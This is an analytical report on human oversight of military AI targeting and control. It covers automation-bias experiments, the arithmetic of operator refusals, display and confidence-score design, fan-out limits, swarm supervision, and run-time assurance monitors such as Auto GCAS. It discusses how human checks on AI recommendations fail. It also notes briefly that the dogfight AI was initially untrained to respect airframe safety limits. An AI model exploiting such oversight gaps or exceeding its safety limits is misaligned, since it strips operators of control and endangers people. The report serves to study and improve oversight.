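Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, simulated drone strikes with 135 university students and 423 people recruited online. Participants saw eight aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with a symbol that meant either enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer. The robot's introduction included a warning that it could be wrong, and the researchers had programmed it to disagree half the time, whether or not the participant was right. Participants could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

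When the robot disagreed, the students reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases and the online participants in 67.3 per cent. The students' accuracy in those trials fell from 72 per cent to 54 per cent, and the online participants' fell from 65 per cent to 41 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

These numbers are alarming, but the participants could not check the robot's advice, because the symbol had disappeared. They also got no feedback that could have shown them the advice was random. Someone who half remembers a symbol and believes the robot recorded it has a decent reason to defer. So the experiment shows what people do when they are unsure, but we learn less from it about whether they overlook evidence in front of them. An officer whose radar has merged two aircraft into one track is in much the same position as these participants.

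In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to tell friendly military aircraft from hostile ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, an adviser then gave a recommendation, randomly set to be right or wrong, and the participant could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

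People with the least background in AI switched their answers after the AI's advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. These are not error rates, because they include switches made after both right and wrong advice. The average participant also identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice.

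A later version of the experiment is more informative because it separates right advice from wrong. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They used the easier rounds, in which the visible features were enough to identify the aircraft. Cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent, but these appear to be shares of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

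A cadet who has already misidentified the aircraft has no reason to switch when the AI gives the same wrong answer. The study records no automation bias in that case, though the error goes uncaught, so the cadets' catch rate is lower than the 90-plus per cent its results may suggest. Cadets got 77 per cent of the practice aircraft right. If they did as well in the easier rounds, about 23 per cent of the AI's errors would have matched a cadet's own mistake and another 8 per cent would have led a cadet to abandon a correct answer, leaving a catch rate of about 70 per cent. The same rough calculation gives about 34 per cent for the civilians, who got 52 per cent of the practice aircraft right. Most of the gap comes from the cadets' greater skill at identifying aircraft, and less from their attitude to the machine.

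Cadets also switched almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 per cent against 4.6 per cent). Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. In this experiment, though, the description was no guide to whether the advice was right, because the researchers had decided that at random. The cadets couldn't have known this. A crew could face the same problem if its software passed extensive tests in conditions unlike those it is fighting in.

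The study reports "algorithm aversion", the rejection of good advice from a machine, in about 45 per cent of trials in both groups. It counts every trial in which a person kept their answer after correct advice, which seems to include trials where that answer was already correct. The figure is therefore poor evidence that cadets distrust AI.

Identifying aircraft by their wings is also very different from using real targeting software. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, came closer by using a high-fidelity replica of an AI decision-support system for military targeting. According to its abstract, which Schneier reproduces in *AI for Military Support* (2026), people's trust in military AI varies with their predispositions, the apparent stakes and the information on the interface. But a finding about trust doesn't show how often people catch errors,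 because a person can distrust machines in general and still miss a particular wrong recommendation.

The same limit applies to Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, in which nearly one hundred US officers each rated their trust in nine imaginary AI-enhanced military technologies. Officers' opinions of a described system are not a close guide to what they do at a console.

*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied 62 US military cadets who spent three months in a command-and-control course with either a robot or a human adviser, then faced a dilemma that traded soldiers' lives against civilians'. About 48 per cent changed their answer after the adviser's recommendation, and the share was almost the same for robot and human advisers. When the adviser then recommended the opposite, 28 of the 30 who had changed their answer changed it again. The dilemma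 had no agreed right answer, so the study could not test whether cadets catch errors, but it did show that three months with an adviser had not made them hard to influence.

### Students, cadets and trained crews

Horowitz and Kahn defended their use of the general public by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft and that there was no reason to expect them to do it differently. The West Point results weaken that defence, since cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as similar civilians. But military training may not explain the difference. The civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after three more years of public experience with AI. The civilians also came from nine countries, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey.

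Cadets are not trained crews either. Sheridan and Hennessy seem right to insist on experienced subjects, because catch rates appear to depend heavily on skill at the underlying task. Students and online volunteers who can barely do the task will defer to the machine too often, so their catch rates will underestimate a good crew's.

Other features of these experiments bias the estimate in the opposite direction. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, so it didn't test how people perform six hours into a watch. Wrong advice was also common because the researchers randomized whether it was correct, whereas a real operator might see only correct recommendations for weeks. Participants always received a recommendation before they could revise an answer, so the experiment could not measure errors of omission.

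A laboratory catch rate can thus be too low or too high, and nobody has a reliable way to convert it into a figure for a particular crew. The experiments are more useful for comparing conditions. People did much worse when they had no independent evidence than when they could see the aircraft's wings, and the same is probably true of crews.

### Why operators learn to stop refusing

Even a skilled and attentive operator has a reason to stop rejecting the software's recommendations, because most rejections can be mistaken when errors are rare. Suppose, for example, that the software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 2 per cent are wrong, and the operator rejects 60 per cent of the wrong ones and 5 per cent of the right ones. The operator catches 12 of the 20 errors but also rejects 49 of the 980 correct recommendations. Only 12 of the 61 rejections, about 20 per cent, are justified.

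So when this operator overrules the software, the software is usually right. Mistaken refusals also tend to be easier to see than correct ones. An enemy bomber that the operator wrongly spares goes on to drop its bombs, but if the operator rightly spares an airliner, perhaps nobody learns that its label was wrong. A commander who scores operators by accuracy will even prefer one who approves everything without reading it, because that produces 20 wrong decisions in 1,000, while checking carefully produces 57.

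In this example, the careful operator prevents 12 wrong engagements but also blocks 49 correct ones, so the operator is still worth having if a wrong approval does more than four times as much harm as a wrong refusal. That is easily true if a wrong approval would destroy an airliner and a wrong refusal would miss a small drone, but perhaps not if a wrong refusal would let a ballistic missile reach a barracks.

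More accurate software makes the operator's position worse because errors become rarer. If the error rate falls tenfold and the operator's habits stay the same, it takes 10,000 recommendations to produce 20 errors, up from 1,000.

| | 2% of recommendations wrong | 0.2% of recommendations wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 20 |
| Errors the operator catches | 12 | 12 |
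| Errors that pass | 8 | 8 |
| Correct recommendations the operator refuses | 49 | 499 |
| Share of refusals that are justified | 12 of 61 (20%) | 12 of 511 (2%) |

The operator's caution is now justified only if a wrong approval is at least about 42 times as harmful as a wrong refusal. For one refusal in five to remain correct, the operator would have to refuse only 0.5 per cent of correct recommendations while still catching 60 per cent of wrong ones. Being more reluctant to refuse won't achieve this, because it lowers both figures. The operator needs better evidence to distinguish correct recommendations from wrong ones.

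This helps to explain why accurate machines produce more automation bias. An operator who approves nearly everything may have reasonably concluded from experience that the machine is right, and will be wrong only in the rare cases the operator is there to catch. One remedy is to make mistaken refusals less harmful. If refusing means holding fire for twenty seconds while someone calls the carrier, most of the 499 mistaken refusals would delay an engagement rather than lose it, provided that twenty seconds are available.

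### The charge that oversight is only assumed

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued in 2022 that policies requiring human oversight rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can provide it. He thinks such untested oversight can be worse than useless, because it lets an agency adopt a flawed algorithm and then avoid responsibility for the harm. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) builds on his argument. Its title, modeled on "greenwashing", refers to the habit of citing a "human in the loop" to make a system look safe without showing what the human achieves.

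The old air-defence requirement of "positive human control" had this weakness, and current procurement rules may share it. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) applies the Pentagon's software-buying rules to a hypothetical targeting program. It finds plenty of high-level guidance on human oversight, but no fixed mechanism for checking that the oversight is technically possible before the program moves from planning to execution.

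*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 study in which Green and Chen gave people pretrial case files, some with an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened racial disparities. Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which people working with AI did significantly worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The losses came in decision tasks. Combining the two lowered performance where the AI was more accurate than people and improved it where the AI was not. This is consistent with the refusal calculations, because a person who is less accurate than the software will usually be wrong to overrule it.

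The watch officer may still be useful despite the review's findings. Beating the better of two decision-makers is a demanding test, and average accuracy treats all errors alike, whereas an armed force keeps the officer mainly to prevent a few terrible ones. In the invented example, the operator lowers overall accuracy but cuts wrong engagements from 20 to 8. *Humanwashing* makes a conceptual argument and reports no new measurements. Its objection that decision systems contain no real loop applies better to a headquarters target list than to an air-defence battery, where sensors, computer and missiles do form a loop.

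Experience, training and accountability may reduce the bias. The evidence on experience includes the cadets' results and the lower switching rate among people who know most about AI. But nobody assigned those people to gain that experience, so they may have differed from the start, and Kahn and colleagues concede that they cannot prove that training made the cadets more careful. Professional expertise does not fully protect against the bias either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* mentions a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI.

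In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested a training intervention with only 24 people, who ran a simulated process plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly. This supports Hawley's call to train crews on difficult cases, but the training did not fully prevent people from following wrong advice.

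Holding people accountable has produced mixed results. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people made fewer automation bias errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In an earlier study of professional pilots, *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier and colleagues found that imposed accountability made no significant difference, but pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Perhaps most professionals already feel responsible, so another instruction adds little, or perhaps careful pilots are more likely to describe themselves as accountable.

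What operators have to answer for also affects their decisions. An officer who must explain every enemy aircraft that escapes, but never has to explain an approval that happened to turn out well, has a strong incentive to approve.

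## What the operator is shown, and how much time the operator has

With better evidence and enough time to read it, the watch officer could reject more wrong labels without rejecting more right ones. Designers largely determine both the evidence and the time before the watch begins, when they decide what to show on the screen and how many tracks or vehicles to assign to one person.

### What a transparent display contains

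Researchers call a display transparent if it shows the operator what the system is doing and why, what it predicts will happen next, and its level of uncertainty. The aim is situation awareness, which *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) divides into perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next.

A bare display would label the aircraft eighty kilometres away only as "hostile". A transparent one might add that the track resembles a bomber's approach because it is descending and silent, that the software predicts a turn toward the base, and that its confidence is 94 per cent. Judging by the accidents aboard Vincennes and Gettysburg, the display should also show whether the altitude is rising or falling and whether the friend-or-foe system is working.

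Software agents create a newer problem. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that maintains the picture of the battle across changes of watch and mixes its own inferences with what the sensors observed. The relieving officer can't tell them apart, and so can't judge how far to rely on the picture.

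Richard and colleagues also summarise other researchers' experiments. More transparent displays tend to improve situation awareness, performance and people's decisions about when to rely on the automation. But some displays demand more mental effort, and the effects vary by task.

Reading explanations may add considerably to the operator's workload. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), online participants watched several drones while software displayed the reasons for each drone's actions. Median workload was 66 and 72.5 in the two quieter scenarios, and about 85 in the two where several events happened together. The drones also took more actions in those two scenarios, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from reading explanations. Pairing each explanation with the event that triggered it helped participants tell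 the drones' actions apart.

*Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2021) notes that giving operators only coarse information often slows their decisions and reduces their awareness. *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (2020), an experiment with large groups of robots, suggests that leaving individual robots off the screen may have reduced operators' stress because they couldn't easily see how fast the group was changing. Low stress is therefore poor evidence that a display works, since operators may be calm only because they are missing information.

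### Explanations and misplaced trust

An explanation helps the officer catch errors only if it would be different if the label were wrong. "Descending, no friendly reply" fits a stray airliner just as well as a bomber, so an officer who reads it may become more confident in the label without learning anything that helps tell the two apart. According to studies that Richard and colleagues summarise, explanations can increase over-reliance, especially when they are hard to follow or only make a recommendation seem more plausible. The description "extensively tested" similarly made the West Point cadets switch more readily, although it gave them no help in telling right answers from wrong ones.

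A more useful explanation points to something the officer can check, such as a scheduled flight that took off late and should now be near that position. But checking takes time, and an officer who skips it must again judge the explanation by how plausible it sounds.

### What a confidence score is worth

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the software is right. For example, of all the labels scored at 94 per cent, 94 in 100 should be correct. If only 80 in 100 are correct, the software is overconfident, and an officer who believes the score will expect 6 errors in every 100 labels when there are actually 20.

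A calibrated score can still be useless for finding errors. In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 recommendations were wrong. Software that scores every recommendation at 98 per cent is perfectly calibrated, but the officer can't tell from the scores which ones are more likely to be wrong. Software that scores 800 of them at 99.5 per cent, with four errors, and the other 200 at 92 per cent, with sixteen errors, is also calibrated, and it lets the officer check those 200 first.

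| | Officer checks all 1,000 | Officer checks only the 200 with low scores |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations caught | 12 | about 10 |
| Wrong recommendations that pass | 8 | about 10 |
| Correct recommendations refused | 49 | about 9 |
| Share of refusals that are justified | 20% | about 50% |

The table assumes, as before, that the officer rejects 60 per cent of the wrong recommendations and 5 per cent of the right ones among those checked. Checking only the low-scoring recommendations lets through about two more errors, but it avoids about forty mistaken rejections and gives the officer five times as long for each check. The result could easily be worse, because the officer may also struggle with the low-scoring cases, and the four high-scoring errors go through unchecked.

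A score can also lose its calibration even if the software has not changed. When a score of 94 per cent is calibrated, about sixteen of the aircraft given that score are hostile for every harmless one. Suppose the force moves the system to a busy strait where harmless aircraft are ten times as common relative to hostile ones. If the two kinds of aircraft otherwise look the same to the software as before, the ratio falls to about 1.6 to one, and the screen still shows 94 per cent although the label is right only 61 per cent of the time.

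### Making the operator answer first

Designers can hide the machine's label until the officer has recorded their own identification. The officer then has to look at the evidence and keeps practising a skill that automation tends to erode. This also creates a record of the officer's judgement before the machine could influence it. After a few hundred disagreements, the force could see whether the officers or the machine had usually been right.

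In the simulated drone strikes and the aircraft-identification experiments, people answered before seeing the machine's answer and still deferred to the machine, especially when they had nothing left to check. None of these experiments had a comparison group that saw the machine's answer first, so they can't show how much answering first helped.

Making an independent identification also takes time. An officer facing one unknown aircraft can probably spare ten seconds for it, but an officer facing thirty incoming missiles can't. The display could prompt for one only when the software's confidence is low, but the officer would soon learn that a prompt means low confidence.

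### The intervention window

The intervention window is the time between the first sign of a machine's error and the last moment at which a person can stop its effect. Within it the operator has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do and act. The watch officer's minute might go like this, with invented times:

| Stage | What the officer does | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
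| Noticing | Sees that the track is close to an airway | 15 |
| Understanding | Compares altitude, speed and scheduled flights | 20 |
| Deciding | Weighs a stray airliner against a bomber | 10 |
| Acting | Rejects the label | 5 |

That leaves ten seconds, too little time for a twenty-second call to a carrier or an air-traffic centre. A faster reject button would save at most five seconds.

An officer in the loop gets a prompt with every label, but an officer on the loop must notice without one that the machine is about to act. In the studies of remote supervision that Richard and colleagues summarise, the time available was consistently one of the strongest predictors of how well people took over, and it often mattered more than experience. A force therefore can't rely on experienced officers to make up for too little time.

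The operator may also have less time when they need it most. In another of their scenarios, software continuously reassigns military units as conditions change. However few officers there are, they have to monitor every item the software produces, so they have the least time for each item when the fighting is most intense.

Designers can sometimes give the operator more time by delaying the irreversible step. In *FleetScape*, drones that the pilot isn't handling can hold position or fly home if something goes wrong. A missile in flight has fewer options, so in air defence most of the extra time has to come before launch.

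### How many systems one person can serve

If one person supervises several systems, an error in one of them may have to wait while the operator deals with another. Computer scientists at Brigham Young University developed the usual way to calculate how many systems a person can manage. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can work acceptably without attention. The time the operator then spends on it is the interaction time. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, use "fan-out" for the number of robots one person can operate at once. In its common form,

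fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a drone can fly unattended for 50 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of the operator's time, the operator can attend to five others like it before returning to it. The fan-out, or the number of drones one operator can handle, is 50 ÷ 10 + 1 = 6.

This assumes that the operator turns to each drone the moment it needs help. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) added the time that vehicles spend waiting. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's* (Corbin, Kunzi and Yue, 2009), a set of course slides on that work, separates the time a vehicle waits while the operator is busy with others from the time the operator takes to respond to a new situation. Both are added to the interaction time in the denominator. If each drone waits 10 seconds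 for attention, the fan-out falls to 50 ÷ (10 + 10) + 1 = 3.5, or three drones in practice.

In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation of several identical aircraft, the time aircraft spent waiting for the operator cut the predicted number one person could control by up to 67 per cent, mostly because operators had lost situation awareness. Even in a highly automated system that needed the operator only for exceptions, waiting cut the number by 36 per cent. Those reductions would lower the six drones to two and just under four, respectively.

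Measured fan-out varies widely. In a simulated search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) found a fan-out of 2.30 for robots that could plan and 1.66 for those that could not. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that Olsen and Wood's tests levelled off at about eight robots. Xu and colleagues had six professional pilots supervise simulated fleets of up to 15 building-inspection drones on a three-dimensional virtual map. The pilots kept track of the situation with five to ten drones, but with more they mostly reacted to alerts.

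### What the formula leaves out

The formula does not include a deadline. Suppose all six drones raise an alarm at once and each alarm takes 10 seconds to handle. The operator starts on the last one after 50 seconds and finishes at 60, just meeting a one-minute deadline. If a proper check takes 20 seconds, the operator can finish only three in time.

An operator whose average workload is low can still face several alerts at once. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates, from measurements of a single laboratory robot, that overseeing ten would take up 8.5 to 30.8 per cent of one person's time, depending on the task. It warns that these averages put no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times. Laboratory robots may well get stuck at unrelated times, but an enemy has a strong reason to make a force's systems need attention together.

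The formula also makes careless supervision look efficient. If the operator approves each action in one second without reading it, the interaction time falls from 10 seconds to 1 and the fan-out rises from 6 to 51. Olsen and Goodrich want interaction effort to fall only if the task is still done well, but in a targeting system nobody may be measuring whether the operator's checks catch errors.

Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010) point out in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* that false alarms also take up time, which the standard model ignores. Perkins (2025) concludes in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* that the older models are too optimistic, partly because their variables mix up what the robot can do with how the person behaves.

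The number of vehicles may also change during a mission. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 online participants seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones, one of which disappeared, and asked them what colour the missing drone was. Adding or removing a few drones between clips had little effect on accuracy, but adding eight or more lowered it. The samples were small, and real software could flag a missing drone automatically. Still, an operator who can manage 20 drones when they are added gradually may do worse if 12 of them arrive at once. Hunt and colleagues consider it impractical to define a universal limit on how many drones one person can manage.

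### One commander and a hundred vehicles

The largest claim about how many machines one person can supervise comes from field trials run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In its CODE programme, one mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, including in trials without communications or GPS, according to *GURU* (2026). Its OFFSET programme used much larger groups, with swarms of small drones and ground robots searching mock towns on Army training sites.

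In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can. They studied one team at the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. In a two-hour shift on November 16, one commander in a virtual-reality headset deployed 103 different vehicles, some of them simulated. In a later shift, the team fielded 140 real and 50 simulated vehicles, but two commanders shared the job.

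The commander directed the 103 vehicles in groups rather than one by one. The team had written a mission plan beforehand, and the opening wave on November 16 was eight orders, each sent to many vehicles. The commander could then order the swarm to survey a building, for example, and the software would choose the vehicles, plan their routes and replace those with low batteries. Both commanders found the work much harder when they had to pick vehicles individually.

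Adams and colleagues estimated workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise, and counted 60 or more on a 100-point scale as overload. Over twelve shifts, 377 of 12,181 estimates, or about 3 per cent, were overloads. But in the first 35 minutes of November 16, when the team was showing visitors as much activity as possible, 16 per cent were. The longest unbroken overload came a little later and lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds, while the commander was trying to work out which vehicles were still active and which needed new batteries. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute in all.

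The estimates are also rough. The headset had no eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues used an average visual workload from a model of one person supervising one aircraft, which is presumably too low for someone watching a hundred vehicles. Stress seems to have inflated the physical part of the estimate. Both commanders had helped to develop the system, so their results are weak evidence of how an ordinary soldier would cope.

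For supervision of weapons, the greater limitation is that the vehicles had an easy recognition task. Printed tags that a camera could easily read stood in for enemies, civilians and bombs, so the commander had few misidentifications to catch, and the study reports no catch rate. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system which made more recognition errors might increase the workload. The radio network also caused problems. When position reports fell half a minute or more behind, one commander, who later said "We were flying blind," kept giving orders.

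Even with one commander, the team needed other people to change batteries, watch for safety hazards and run the equipment. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), an account of an OFFSET swarm, lists five human roles, including an engineer who monitored the network and the health of individual robots.

A DARPA underground exploration competition came closer to testing whether a supervisor catches errors. The rules allowed each team one human supervisor, and *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes a team that had planned for very little intervention. At the team's first field event, the supervisor noticed that robots were sometimes reporting the wrong objects or locations. The supervisor's workload grew substantially as the fleet got larger, until small improvements to the interface reduced it. One person can therefore catch some of a robot team's errors in the field, but the paper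 does not show what share.

### What could go into a specification

Designers can already use some of these results. A specification could require the display to show the measurements behind each label, including whether they are rising or falling, and to flag any sensor that has stopped working. The accidents support these requirements, and so do the experiments in which people did much worse when they had no evidence of their own to check.

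A specification could also state how many alerts may arrive together and require that the operator be able to finish the last one within the intervention window. Checking this requirement is mostly arithmetic, but the developer would have to measure the interaction time with trained crews who are really checking the recommendations, both right and wrong. A design that exceeds the ceiling given by the fan-out formula will almost certainly overload its operator, and a mass attack may cause overload even below that ceiling.

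Setting a fixed number of vehicles per operator would be premature, because reported figures range from fewer than two to more than a hundred, depending on the task and on what counts as supervising. Confidence scores are worth displaying only if the force keeps checking them against outcomes where it is fighting, which requires finding out afterward what each aircraft was. Explanations may help, as may displays that make the operator answer before seeing the system's answer, but both should be tested on the actual console, with planted errors, before anyone makes them mandatory.

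## Automatic monitors that stop a machine or a person

A run-time monitor might help when an operator has ten seconds for a check that takes twenty, because it needs only a fraction of a second and isn't affected by boredom. A better display wouldn't help much in that situation. The US Air Force already flies a monitor that takes control of the aircraft from the pilot, and it has saved several pilots' lives. It is much less clear whether the same idea could stop an attack on the wrong building.

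### The switching rule

Engineers call this method run-time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a primary controller that does the job and may be too complex to verify, and a much simpler backup controller that can only bring the system to safety. The primary controller can be a person or a neural network (a program that learned its behaviour from data). The monitor works the same way for both because it uses only the system's state and the command the primary controller is about to send.

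In one common design, the monitor repeats these steps many times a second:

1. It reads the present state, such as height and speed, and the proposed command.
2. It predicts the state a moment later if the command goes through.
3. It simulates the backup controller's recovery from that predicted state.
4. If the whole recovery stays within the allowed states, the command passes unchanged. Otherwise the backup takes over now.

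Let x′ be the predicted next state, A the set of allowed states, and φ(t, x′) the state that the backup controller would reach *t* seconds after starting from x′. The monitor switches to the backup if

φ(t, x′) is outside A for some t ≥ 0

The backup takes over when one more step would leave no safe recovery. A monitor that checked only the present state would act too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can no longer stop in time. A computer can't simulate a recovery forever, so designers choose a safe condition in which the simulation can end, such as a car standing still or an aircraft circling.

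Suppose an aircraft is sinking at *v* metres per second. Its recovery consists of one second to roll the wings level, during which it keeps sinking, and then a pull-up with an upward acceleration of *a*. The height it loses is roughly

v × 1 + v² ÷ 2a

If *v* is 150 metres per second and *a* is 40 metres per second squared, the aircraft loses 150 + 281 = 431 metres of height. That value of *a* is about the net upward acceleration in a 5 g pull-up, after subtracting gravity. With a 50-metre buffer, the aircraft needs 481 metres. If the monitor checks every tenth of a second, the aircraft sinks 15 metres between checks.

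| Height now | Height at the next check | Height needed | Who flies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 485 m | 481 m | Pilot |
| 485 m | 470 m | 481 m | Backup |

The backup takes over at 485 metres and the aircraft levels out 54 metres above the ground, having lost 431 metres. At twice the sink rate it would lose 1,425 metres, more than three times as much. A backup that always took over at the same height would therefore either act too late in a steep dive or constantly interrupt a pilot who is flying low on purpose.

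Engineers have to verify the monitor, the backup and the switch between them, but they needn't repeat that work when someone retrains the primary controller. This makes the approach attractive for AI systems that change every few months, and Hobbs and colleagues see it as a near-term route to certification. But the guarantee depends on an accurate model of the aircraft. If the real pull-up in the example achieves 30 metres per second squared instead of 40, the recovery takes 525 metres and the aircraft hits the ground. Hobbs and colleagues also say that engineers still need some confidence in the primary controller, even with a monitor.

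### Auto GCAS

According to Air Force Materiel Command, the Air Force lost 87 F-16s and 69 lives between 1979 and around 2010 to "controlled flight into terrain", in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. This can happen when pilots black out in tight turns, lose their sense of which way is up, or concentrate on a target for too long.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, compares the aircraft's predicted recovery path with a digital map of the terrain. If the path would touch the ground or a buffer above it, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft will clear the terrain. Pilots already knew this manoeuvre from their training, which helped them trust it.

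*Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP* (Skoog 2009), a briefing by the NASA manager of the test project, lists the design criteria in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, prevent collisions. One reason to put preventing collisions last is that pilots can turn Auto GCAS off, and one told researchers that a single false "fly-up" would probably make them do it.

The designers therefore had to define unnecessary interference. In a 1995 study, pilots dived toward the ground and started a recovery when they felt they had to. From the results, the designers concluded that an alert pilot would pull up at least 1.5 seconds before recovery became impossible. By their definition, Auto GCAS isn't interfering if it acts with less than 1.5 seconds left. In the worked example, 1.5 seconds is 225 metres of height, so the 50-metre buffer easily meets this criterion.

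Other rules forbid Auto GCAS to act during landing or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is too slow to complete the manoeuvre. The pilot can interrupt a recovery or choose smaller buffers for low flying. The system also must not act when a subsystem it depends on has failed, because a faulty navigation unit could otherwise make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground. A check like this could have helped the crew of USS Gettysburg, who didn't know that their friend-or-foe equipment had failed. Because of these rules, Auto GCAS gives no protection in some real emergencies.

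The testers simulated every run before flying it. Pilots then dived at smooth ground and at a mountain, first with at least four seconds to spare, then with three, two and 1.5. The crew could end the sequence if they became uncomfortable, and staff in a control room watched for reasons to abort. An earlier research F-16 had made more than 2,500 automatic recoveries over 22 years of development. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance flight testing* (2010) reports at least 1,600 more, over 103 flights and 141 flight hours. On the last flight, the system did not activate needlessly even when the aircraft was low enough for an engineer aboard to see dust rising from the desert floor.

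The Air Force began fielding Auto GCAS on F-16s in autumn 2014, as *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives* (Doby, 2014) had announced. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona blacked out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His jet fell from more than 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor radioed him three times to recover, and an automatic voice in the cockpit told him to pull up, but he was unconscious and couldn't respond. Auto GCAS took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

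In the latest official count, the Air Force Research Laboratory credits the system with saving ten aircraft and eleven pilots, with the most recent confirmed save in July 2020. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, claims twelve aircraft and thirteen pilots on an undated page, *Auto GCAS*. The Air Force began fielding the system on the F-35 in 2019, and the Navy will start installing it on Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

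Before Auto GCAS, the Air Force lost just under three F-16s a year this way. Ten saves in about six years is about 1.7 a year, which suggests that the system prevents a substantial share of these crashes. The comparison is rough because the fleet and its missions changed and not every F-16 had the system. The count also omits any crashes that Auto GCAS failed to prevent, so it doesn't show whether the system achieved the 98 per cent reduction that the Air Force wanted. False fly-ups aren't counted either.

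It is still the strongest example of software that overrides a military operator. Its successes are also much easier to count than a Patriot crew's, because a recording of a save shows an aircraft heading into the ground.

### Machine-learned controllers on the X-62A

On the X-62A, a modified F-16, people supervised the machine instead. DARPA began its Air Combat Evolution programme in 2019 to find out whether pilots could trust AI in close-range air combat. DARPA (2023) reports that the winning AI system beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator in August 2020. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports a score of 5–0 but adds that the developers hadn't yet trained the AI to follow safety guidelines, including those that keep a pilot from breaking the jet.

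That makes the simulated victories less impressive, because the human pilot had presumably learned to respect those limits. Before the AI flew a real aircraft, the programme added rules against overloading the airframe, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*.

The AI began flying the X-62A in December 2022. It flew 21 missions before the dogfights, with two pilots aboard who switched between versions of the software. In September 2023, the X-62A flew dogfights against a human-piloted F-16 over two weeks. According to Edwards Air Force Base, machine learning had historically been prohibited because of the high risk and the lack of independent control. The safety pilots on the X-62A could disconnect the AI independently, but they never had to during the dogfights. DARPA says the aircraft never violated human norms for safe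 flight (Breaking Defense, 2024).

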